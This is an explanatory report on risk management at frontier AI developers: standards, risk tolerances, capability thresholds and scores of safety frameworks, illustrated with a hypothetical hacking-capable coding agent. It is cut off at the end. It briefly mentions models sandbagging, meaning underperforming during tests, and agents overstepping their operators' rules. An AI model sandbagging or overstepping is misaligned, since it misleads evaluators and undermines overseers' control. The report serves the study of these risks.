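# Risk Management in AI Companies: How Policies, Safety Cases, Audits and Accountability Fit Together

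## What is a governance stack, and which failure is each layer meant to catch?

Risk management in an AI company means finding out what harm its systems could do, deciding how much risk to accept, and keeping the risk below that level. Inside the company, staff test models, executives write policies and a board oversees both. Auditors, customers, insurers, courts and regulators do the rest from outside. A *governance stack* is the set of these arrangements, and each arrangement with its own task and people is a *layer*. The stack matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws identify them by the computing power they use in training and by their revenue.

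Most of the layers are older than AI, and industries with long experience of managing risk routinely apply them to it. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI. The framework's headings include risk classification, accountability, vendor risk, documentation, internal audit and reporting. A frontier developer needs much the same layers, even though it builds the technology rather than buying it as a bank does.

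### The coding agent

A hypothetical developer is about to release a coding agent, an AI system that reads a customer's code, runs programs, and finds and fixes bugs for hours unsupervised. The agent can find vulnerabilities in other people's software just as well as in the customer's. An attacker could rent it, split a break-in into harmless-looking tasks, and steal patient records from a hospital that has no dealings with the developer.

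There are several ways to arrive at that outcome, and they have little to do with one another.

- Nobody at the company thinks of it. The testers check whether the agent writes insecure code or leaks passwords, and never ask what a burglar would do with it.
- A security engineer does think of it and writes a memo. Everyone agrees that the skill is worrying. But nobody has fixed the level of skill at which a release stops, so the release goes ahead.
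- The company has fixed a level, and nine days before launch the agent scores above it. The head of product calls the test unrealistic and ships anyway.
- The agent scores below the limit, but the score is wrong. Perhaps the testers gave it an hour where an attacker would give it a week. Perhaps the model performed below its real ability during the test, which researchers call sandbagging.
- The reviewers who approved the release report to the executive whose bonus depends on the launch date. Or they work for an outside firm that hopes for next year's contract.
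- The release was sound, and then a customer resells access to people it has never checked.
- The break-in happens and the hospital pays for it. The attacker is anonymous, the hospital has no contract with the developer, and the developer's lawyers reply that their client only sold a tool.

Fixing one of these failures does little to fix the others, which is the basic reason to have several layers. A harder hacking test would help with the wrong score, but it would do nothing about a head of product who is free to ignore the result. The layers may also cover each other's gaps, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

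### Hazard, risk, control and residual risk

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. Here it is the agent's ability to break into computers, which exists whether or not anyone uses it. It can cause damage when an attacker points the agent at a target, or when the agent oversteps its task with no attacker involved. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from the US standards institute and two US security agencies, covers the second case. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures, without being directed to by the operator or an adversary. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now write where most people write AI.) The hospital break-in is therefore ordinary misuse under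 that definition.

*Risk* has two definitions in general use, and *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) presents both. ISO 31000, the general guidelines on risk management from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The second definition suits the coding agent better because the first depends on the objectives of the organisation managing the risk, and the developer may not have made protecting a hospital's records one of its objectives.

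A *control* is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a filter on the agent's inputs, an identity check on new customers, or a rule that two people must approve a release. ISO (2023) gives this definition in its standard for AI management systems and notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once controls are in place, and it is easy to underestimate. A filter that stops nine out of ten malicious requests can leave much more than a tenth of the risk, because attackers can try again. If an attacker tries twenty times, with the same independent chance each time, the probability that at least one request gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Adding a second control that closes the account after three blocked requests lowers this to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, if the attacker cannot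 open another account. The residual risk therefore depends on what other controls surround the filter and whether attackers can evade them.

### The risk management cycle

ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018) sets out the standard steps for managing a risk. It is meant for organisations of any size in any sector, so the steps are abstract, and the coding agent example helps to make them concrete.

Before the cycle begins, the developer has to define the scope, context and criteria, which ISO (2018) places ahead of any assessment. This means deciding what the agent is for, who will use it, and how to judge whether a risk is large or small. The context is fairly clear for a coding agent, but much less so for the general-purpose model underneath, which, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, has no single application by design.

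*Identifying* risks means finding, recognising and describing them. ISO suggests things to look for, such as sources of risk, possible events, who might suffer, and the limits of what the organisation knows, but doesn't list specific dangers. Engineers in other fields have techniques for this, such as fault tree analysis, in which they start from a bad event and work backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. If the developer's staff started from "someone steals the hospital's records", they would find that the theft requires an attacker with an account, an agent with enough skill, and a filter that misses the requests. Few people have examined how well such techniques work for frontier AI.

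To *analyse* a risk is to understand it well enough to estimate its level. The developer would run the agent against practice networks and count the successful intrusions. The level of risk also depends on how many attackers would try, how many real systems have the same weaknesses, and how much harm a break-in does to the victim. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies' own policies rarely explain how to get from test results to the likelihood and severity of real harm. Analysis also covers the existing controls and how well they work.

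To *evaluate* a risk is to compare the estimate with the criteria and decide what to do. The developer can accept the risk, keep its present controls, look for better ones, or study the question further. AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, which ISO counts as part of analysis, and the two meanings cause confusion.

*Treating* a risk means removing its source, making the harm less likely or limiting the consequences. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in product standards, ranks safe design first, guards second and information for users last. Safe design is hard to apply to the coding agent because the dangerous skill is close to the one customers pay for, and a model that knew nothing about software flaws would be a poor product. The developer therefore relies mostly on guards such as filters and account checks. After treatment, the developer evaluates the risk again.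 If the residual risk is still too high, it adds further controls or holds back the release.

To *monitor* is to keep checking after release. Attackers learn, and someone may build tools that make the same model more effective, so a safeguard that was adequate at release may not be adequate later. Throughout the cycle, the organisation also consults the people concerned and keeps records, without which nobody outside the project could check the earlier steps.

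### General standards and a company's own framework

ISO 31000 is guidance, and companies cannot be certified against it. ISO published the current edition in 2018 and confirmed it in 2023. It has since marked the standard for revision, and a new text had reached the committee-draft stage by March 2026.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023. An outside auditor can certify that a company conforms to it, as Techopedia's *What is ISO/IEC 42001?* explains. The first edition is still current and is now also a European standard; the Slovenian standards body, SIST (2026), published its version in May 2026. To conform, a company needs an AI policy, a process for assessing and treating risks, an assessment of how its systems affect people and societies, internal audits, and regular management reviews. It must also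 write a "statement of applicability", which lists every control it considers necessary and justifies what it has included or left out. ISO (2023) presents the standard as a way to manage AI across a whole company, without going into the details of particular applications. A certificate on the developer's website would therefore be decent evidence that the developer has a process, but would tell us very little about this coding agent.

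The American counterpart is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is voluntary and meant for every sector. It divides the work into four functions:

- *Govern*: set up the policies, roles and habits that the other three need. This one applies at every stage.
- *Map*: work out the setting in which a particular system will operate and what could go wrong there.
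- *Measure*: test the system and track the risks.
- *Manage*: decide which risks come first and act on them.

The NIST framework overlaps substantially with the ISO cycle. In July 2025 the White House directed NIST to revise version 1.0 and remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the four functions. Version 1.0 is the latest finished text until NIST completes the draft.

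None of these documents sets a level of hacking skill at which a model's release must stop. A frontier developer sets that level, if anyone does, in its *safety framework*, its own written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Companies use various names for it, such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 versions of five of these policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, with the international standards.

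The biggest difference is that ISO gives organisations a procedure for finding risks, whereas the companies mostly start from a fixed list that includes biological weapons and cyberattacks. This works well for the coding agent, since hacking is on the list and will be tested, but a danger that nobody has listed may not be. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that most came close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

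The standards judge a risk by its likelihood and consequences, while the companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards when a model reaches them. A threshold is easier to test than a probability of disaster, but it is harder to know how much risk the company has accepted by choosing it. The company policies are far more specific about what to do when a model reaches a threshold. Meta, for example, tied its thresholds to decisions to stop development, withhold release or release. Several policies also provide for misuse filters, staged release or stress-testing by outsiders, which the general standards seldom mention. But the standards require management to provide enough people and money for risk management, and most of the companies were vague or silent about that.

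The companies had a reason not to simply adopt the older approach. Aviation and similar industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, as Stelling and colleagues note, but an AI developer may not get that chance. Some possible harms are irreversible, abilities can improve faster than safeguards, a model might hide what it can do, and competition adds pressure to release early. All of this favours specific commitments made in advance, which a general standard reviewed every five years is poorly suited to provide. Ziosi and colleagues would combine the two approaches, which seems right for the coding agent. The developer's framework would set the limit on hacking skill, and the standards would require the developer to justify that limit and keep looking for dangers not on its list.

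### The layers and their tasks

The safety framework and the risk assessment behind it are two layers of the stack. A third is documentation, most importantly the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Internal checks are a fourth. Many companies outside AI organize these checks on the "three lines" model, which separates the people who take risks, the people who challenge them and the people who audit both groups. The remaining layers involve outsiders.

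| Layer | Failure it should catch | What it produces | Who acts on that | Which layer it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Nobody foresees the risk | Threat scenarios, test results, estimates of likelihood and severity | Staff who write the safety framework and build safeguards | Contract terms, for information on how customers use the agent |
| Safety framework | People foresee the risk but set no limit | Limits, and the action that follows when a model crosses one | Executives who decide on release | Risk assessment |
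| Documentation and safety cases | The evidence is wrong, or does not support the conclusion | A written argument with its evidence; periodic risk reports | Internal reviewers, the board, outside auditors | Risk assessment for the evidence, safety framework for the limit |
| Internal checks and board oversight | The company sets a limit and ignores it | Approvals, objections, internal audit findings | The chief executive and the board | Documentation and safety cases |
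| External audit | The people who check depend on those they check | An independent opinion on the company's claims and practices | The board, regulators, customers, insurers | Documentation, and internal staff who grant access |
| Contract terms | A customer misuses the product | Duties for customers, and a right to cut them off | The developer's and the customer's staff | Risk assessment, to know which uses are dangerous |
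| Liability and insurance | Victims go without compensation | Damages, insurance payouts, premiums | Courts and insurers, and executives who face the cost | Documentation, as evidence of what the developer knew |

In nearly every row, the last column leads back to risk assessment. If the testers underestimate the coding agent's hacking skill, their estimate goes into the safety case and then to the board. An external auditor who reads the safety case without repeating the tests will pass the same estimate on to the insurer.

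## How does a developer decide how much risk is too much?

To decide whether the coding agent is too dangerous to release, the developer needs an estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get both. It borrows much of the procedure from nuclear power and aviation, and recommends that companies do most of the work before the final training run, when they are under less commercial pressure to cut corners.

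### From a list of dangers to a limit

The developer starts by looking for known risks in published research and lists of AI risks. It leaves a risk out only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply, and it writes down why. To find unknown risks, Campos and colleagues recommend *open-ended red teaming*, in which testers inside and outside the company probe the model without a fixed list of harms. The testers might notice, for example, that a model can now take in very long documents. Even if the model learned nothing dangerous in training, it could become dangerous once a user pastes in the right material, such as a customer giving the coding agent a library of leaked hacking tools.

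Next the developer builds a *risk model*, a step-by-step account of how a danger turns into harm. Nuclear engineers combine fault trees with event trees, which start from a first failure and follow its possible consequences. In the risk model for the coding agent, an attacker opens an account, asks for help, gets past the safeguards, breaks into the hospital and does damage. Someone can at least try to estimate the probability of each step.

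The developer also has to set a *risk tolerance*, the greatest risk it will accept. Campos and colleagues prefer to state this as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time, such as an expected amount of damage per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, they suggest describing a harmful scenario and capping its probability. Their example is a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit would be very high, but they mean it only as an illustration.

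Engineers can't measure a risk tolerance directly, so the developer translates it into thresholds for two kinds of indicator. A *key risk indicator* (KRI) is a measurable sign of how large the risk is, such as a score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of attacks it stops. The thresholds are paired, so if the KRI reaches a certain level, the KCI must reach a matching level. Once the developer has set the tolerance and one threshold, it can use the risk model to work out the other.

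Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional rule. If a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the company must protect it to a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage under 1 percent a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the top Cybench score at about 93 percent, so a company using that rule would now need a harder test.

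Campos and colleagues propose that a company halt development if its safeguards can't reach the required level, and resume only when they can. If the safeguards do reach that level, the company compares the residual risk with its risk tolerance and keeps measuring both indicators during training and after release.

### The coding agent in numbers

Suppose the developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its agent causes major harm, such as a hospital losing its emergency department for a week. The developer expects attackers to make 100 serious attempts a year, of which 1 percent would need the agent's help to succeed. The safeguards miss 1 percent of those, and a tenth of the attacks they miss cause major harm.

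100 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

Strictly speaking, this is the expected number of major incidents per year, but at such small values it is almost the same as the probability of having one. The risk is therefore 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the tolerance. To find out how good the safeguards need to be, the developer divides the tolerance by the other three inputs:

0.0001 ÷ (100 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.001

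The safeguards must miss no more than 0.1 percent of the attacks in which the agent would be decisive, and this limit falls as the agent gets better at hacking.

| Attempts in which the agent's help is decisive | Share of these that the safeguards may miss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.01% |

The developer can't observe the left-hand column before release, so it would use a test score as its KRI and ask experts which score corresponds to each row. The right-hand column is the KCI threshold. It applies to whole attacks rather than single requests, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets past a filter.

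Campos and colleagues compare the risk tolerance to a budget that the developer divides among the harms its models might cause. If the developer allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of each of ten separate scenarios, it has accepted about a 1 in 1,000 chance that at least one of them will happen.

### How much the answer can move

The inputs above are hypothetical, and a real developer would struggle to find much more reliable values for most of them. Because the inputs are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any one changes the result tenfold. With 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, the risk is 1 in 100 and the safeguards must miss no more than 0.01 percent. With 10 attempts, the risk is 1 in 10,000 and the existing safeguards are just good enough.

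Several inputs are likely to be wrong at once. Suppose the developer is 90 percent sure that each of the four is within a factor of ten of the truth, and that the errors are independent. Some errors will cancel out, but the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 100 each way, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. To be 95 percent sure of staying within its tolerance, the developer would have to aim for a central estimate of 1 in a million, which means safeguards that miss 0.001 percent.

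Some of these inputs could realistically be wrong by a factor of ten. The number of attempts is especially hard to estimate, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. It follows the general method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which multiplies frequency, probability and harm, and uses expert estimates where there is no data. For one ransomware scenario, nine security experts estimated how AI at various skill levels would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

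The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's figure was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Since experts are slow and expensive, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five security experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70 percent lower. For the scenario as a whole, the humans' estimate of how much AI raises the risk could be more than ten times the language model's. Without a record of real outcomes, we can't tell which was closer. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and published them partly so that experts can see where they disagree.

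The best public evidence on the share of attacks in which the agent is decisive comes from a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. In the results Anterola and colleagues collected, no model released before April 2026 completed all 32 steps. Two models released that month did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 56 percent, a nearly twentyfold range. There is further uncertainty because the simulation may not closely resemble a hospital's network.

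The developer can at least test its own safeguards. But the safeguards would have to catch every one of about 3,000 independent simulated attacks to show with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than 0.1 percent of attacks, and real attackers will try things that the testers didn't. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would want to measure, including how often identity checks accept impostors, users talk the model out of its refusals, and thieves take over legitimate accounts. They warn that some of these figures may not be publicly available.

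The size of the harm is uncertain too. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central estimate.

### What a 2026 risk model can support

In one of the few quantitative models from 2026, Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm that AI adds through ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They estimate that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To reduce this to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of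 the unrestricted level.

The researchers acknowledge that many of their inputs are guesses, so they make only one strong claim, that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion a year. Whether access limited to vetted customers would also exceed $1 billion depends on which figure is right. They also leave out the good that defenders could do with the same model. Most of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, which they think defenders are best equipped to handle, but about $18 billion would remain even if defenders cancelled out all the harm from those crimes.

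The $1 billion limit is harder to defend. Anterola and colleagues took it from Californian law, where it refers to damage from a single incident, and compared it with a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, a mismatch they acknowledge. Nobody has decided that $1 billion a year is the most damage society should tolerate, so their model is more useful for estimating how strong safeguards must be to meet a given limit than for judging whether a release is unacceptable. When they tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to produce a number.

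### Capability thresholds

These difficulties help explain why most companies set their limits in terms of what a model can do. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, rates a model's cyber capability as "High" if it can automate complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold is closer to a statement of risk. It applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", though it doesn't quantify "severe".

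*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with explicit limits on risk. The main advantage of capability thresholds is that a company can test for a capability far more reliably than it can estimate a risk. An explicit limit on risk also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. In the coding-agent example, the developer could approve its own release by assuming 10 attempts a year instead of 100, and nobody could easily prove the assumption wrong.

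Murray and colleagues object to capability thresholds because a company that never estimates the risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are sufficient. A threshold can also stay the same while the risk grows, for instance if ten times as many criminals start using AI tools. Koessler and colleagues add that a risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable all along. It also lets the company adopt better safeguards later, whereas a rule requiring particular measures might lock in poor ones.

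They recommend that a company choose a tolerable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a release. The coding-agent calculation is good enough to help set the thresholds. It shows that an agent whose help is decisive ten times as often needs safeguards that miss a tenth as much, even if the estimated number of attempts is badly wrong. But it isn't good enough to settle a dispute with the head of product nine days before launch, because it is much easier to argue with than a test score.

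A capability threshold can only trigger safeguards if the company has set one. Anterola and colleagues compare how companies responded to the two releases of April 2026. GPT-5.5 met OpenAI's definition of "High", and OpenAI introduced additional safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of the policy had put off setting one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic did limit the model to selected organisations, as Epoch AI recounted that June, but it hadn't committed in advance to doing so at a given score. Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that any model that completes the simulated network at all within a fixed computing budget should trigger stronger safeguards. This rule doesn't depend on their dollar estimates.

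### Where experts disagree

Companies often express their conclusions in words rather than numbers. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describe the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and unknown severe, pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". (*Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rated that model's loss-of-control risk as "Limited", on the grounds that people could still audit the model, measure its behaviour before release and intervene. Such words can summarise the evidence reasonably, but one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000. In the coding-agent example, the developer would accept the second risk but not the first.

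*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review by 29 researchers of what remains unsettled at each stage of the process, discusses whether numbers would be better than words. Numbers are easier to compare and add up, but they can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. There is no historical data on which to base numbers for loss of control, and some researchers doubt that harms such as discrimination can be put on a scale at all. The review doesn't take a side, but it notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts both words and numbers, and requires a *safety margin* between the estimated risk and the limit. It also found that companies often leave this margin out. The gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million suggests that the margin for the coding agent would be large.

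A second dispute concerns *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds compared with some baseline. The Beam report's assessment of chemical weapons takes this approach, giving weight to the fact that comparable capability is already widely available. The reasoning is sound, since withholding the coding agent does little to protect the hospital if attackers can get equally good help from a rival's product. But Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. They warn that the total risk can rise gradually while every release looks acceptable. If each release is allowed to raise the total risk by a tenth, the total can more than double after eight releases.

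There is also little agreement on how to combine risks of different kinds. Established standards sometimes let an organisation accept more of one risk if it has reduced another by at least as much. It is unclear whether an AI company could offset a higher risk of cyberattacks with a lower risk of discrimination, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release. Under most company policies, developers judge each risk separately and don't assess the total.

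### Who sets the limit

In aviation and nuclear power, regulators decide how much risk is acceptable, rather than the companies that profit from it. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues calculate that this is once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. For nuclear reactors, Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a government agency sets the acceptable risk and the operator has to prove that its plant meets it. The limit for damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year in the US and 1 in 100,000 in France. British regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. They also expect operators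 to keep reducing risks until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

AI companies mostly set their own limits. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no developer that had explicitly stated its risk tolerance. Each developer was instead setting it indirectly through its choice of safeguards, so outsiders could hardly tell how much risk it accepted. Campos's and Koessler's teams both think regulators have a better claim to set the limits, because the public bears much of the risk. The hospital in the example gains nothing from the release and has no say in it.

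But a regulator could not just copy the figures from aviation. If it imposed a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the coding agent today, neither the regulator nor the developer could tell whether the agent met it, because the risk estimates may be wrong by a factor of 100. Until governments set limits, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own tolerances, consult the public about them, and justify any large departure from what other dangerous industries accept.

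## What does a written safety framework commit a company to?

Suppose the coding agent scores above the level that worried the developer's security engineers. The company still has to decide what to do. With nine days to launch, the head of product will argue that the test is unrealistic, and many colleagues will want to agree. A safety framework sets the response before anyone knows which product it will delay. If the company publishes the framework, outsiders can also compare the company's actions with its promises.

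Both benefits depend on the wording. An outsider can in principle tell whether a developer has broken a commitment such as "we will not release the agent until our safeguards stop 99.9 percent of attacks", but a developer that writes "we may delay a release where appropriate" complies whether or not it delays.

### The usual parts

Most frameworks cover the same ground, though some cover it in a sentence. For the coding agent, the parts might look like this:

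- *Thresholds*: the agent can break into the simulated corporate network without human help.
- *Required safeguards*: filters and account checks together miss no more than 0.1 percent of attacks, and thieves can't easily copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
- *Conditions for pausing*: if the filters aren't ready, the company holds back the release. If it can't protect the weights, it stops training.
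- *Who decides*: the chief executive and a named safety officer decide together, and tell the board.
- *How the text may change*: only the board can approve a change, and the company publishes the old and new versions with its reasons.

A framework's rule about changes matters because the other parts do little to constrain the company if the chief executive can raise a risk threshold on the day an AI agent crosses it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

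### What twelve companies promised

Twelve AI companies have published the safety frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six others that made the same promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published theirs when Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, assessed the twelve. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, two more checked the scores, and the team published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

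Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best single company | Every competitor's best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
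| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The scores are low partly because the criteria come from a procedure that Campos's team adapted from aviation and nuclear power, industries that took decades to develop their practices. Scores below 54 percent are harder to justify, because a company could reach that level by adopting only commitments that at least one competitor has already put in writing. The gap is widest in governance, where a company mostly needs to decide who is responsible for what, which requires no new science.

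Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks for discretionary language. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Google DeepMind covered more kinds of risk than any other company but relied heavily on such wording, and scored 20 percent. Meta scored 21 percent, partly because it had written out specific threat scenarios, including an automated break-in at a well-protected company. On AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard that also covers things like published safety research, Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

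Some commitments also weakened from one version to the next without a clear justification. xAI's draft framework, for example, included specific capability thresholds. The final version, published in August 2025, left them out, and by then xAI had released a model, Grok 4, that exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. If a company doesn't log its changes and explain them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it dropped a commitment because it learned something new or because the commitment was inconvenient.

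Stelling and colleagues stress that they scored documents, not conduct, so a careless company with an impressive framework will outscore a careful one that writes little down. They also checked only that a commitment was present, not that it was any good, so a company could earn points for a threshold set so high that nothing would reach it. The rankings call for caution too, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, as the team discloses, and because some of the same researchers designed the procedure behind the criteria. The scores are still decent evidence of how much each company had promised by 2025.

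### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most useful framework to follow over time, because Anthropic keeps the old versions online. It published the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version defined levels of capability and matched each to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. People in the field call this an *if-then commitment*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

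Anthropic loosened the details of its framework in October 2024. It stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It extended the time between full assessments from three months to six. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer between the models it had tested and the threshold, because nobody knew how to measure one with confidence. If a model could copy itself and survive on its own, the company now had to test it further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, rather than apply them automatically.

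Anthropic gave practical reasons for most of this. It said, for instance, that the three-month schedule had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also admitted that it had failed in several ways to follow the first version exactly. One round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and in one area the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The new version relaxed the rules on both timing and the buffer. A company can reasonably replace a rule that doesn't work, but if it has just failed to meet that rule, it needs to explain the change publicly, as Anthropic did.

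In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the list of attackers that its security had to withstand. The list had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than by stealing it.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. On 2 December, the company still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

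| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What a threshold leads to | A required set of safeguards | The company's own plans, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| If the safeguards aren't ready | No training or deployment | A required delay in some situations that depend on competitors |
| Future safety work | Non-binding descriptions of planned safeguards | Public goals, which Anthropic grades itself |
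| Account of the risks | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, from 2024 | Risk reports every three to six months |

The main change is that Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks every developer should do. The two can differ widely, as they do at the threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. At that point, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment, improve its internal attack testing and publish the findings. A company could do all of these worthwhile things and still have a model that a foreign intelligence service can steal.

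A developer that used version 3.4 as a template would also have no specific rule for the coding agent, because the policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks.

Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

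A duty to delay survives in an appendix, for models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning that they cross the automated-research threshold. It applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
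- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

In the case between these, several companies are close together and some are careless. The public would most want somebody to slow down in this case, but the policy lets Anthropic decide whether to do so.

In place of the old requirements, Anthropic publishes risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. The goals do have some force. In February 2026, the company aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for getting past its biological and chemical weapons filters that was at least as good as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October,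 after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. That achievement is specific and useful, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result, and it would have faced no penalty beyond embarrassment if it had failed.

### OpenAI's exception for competitors

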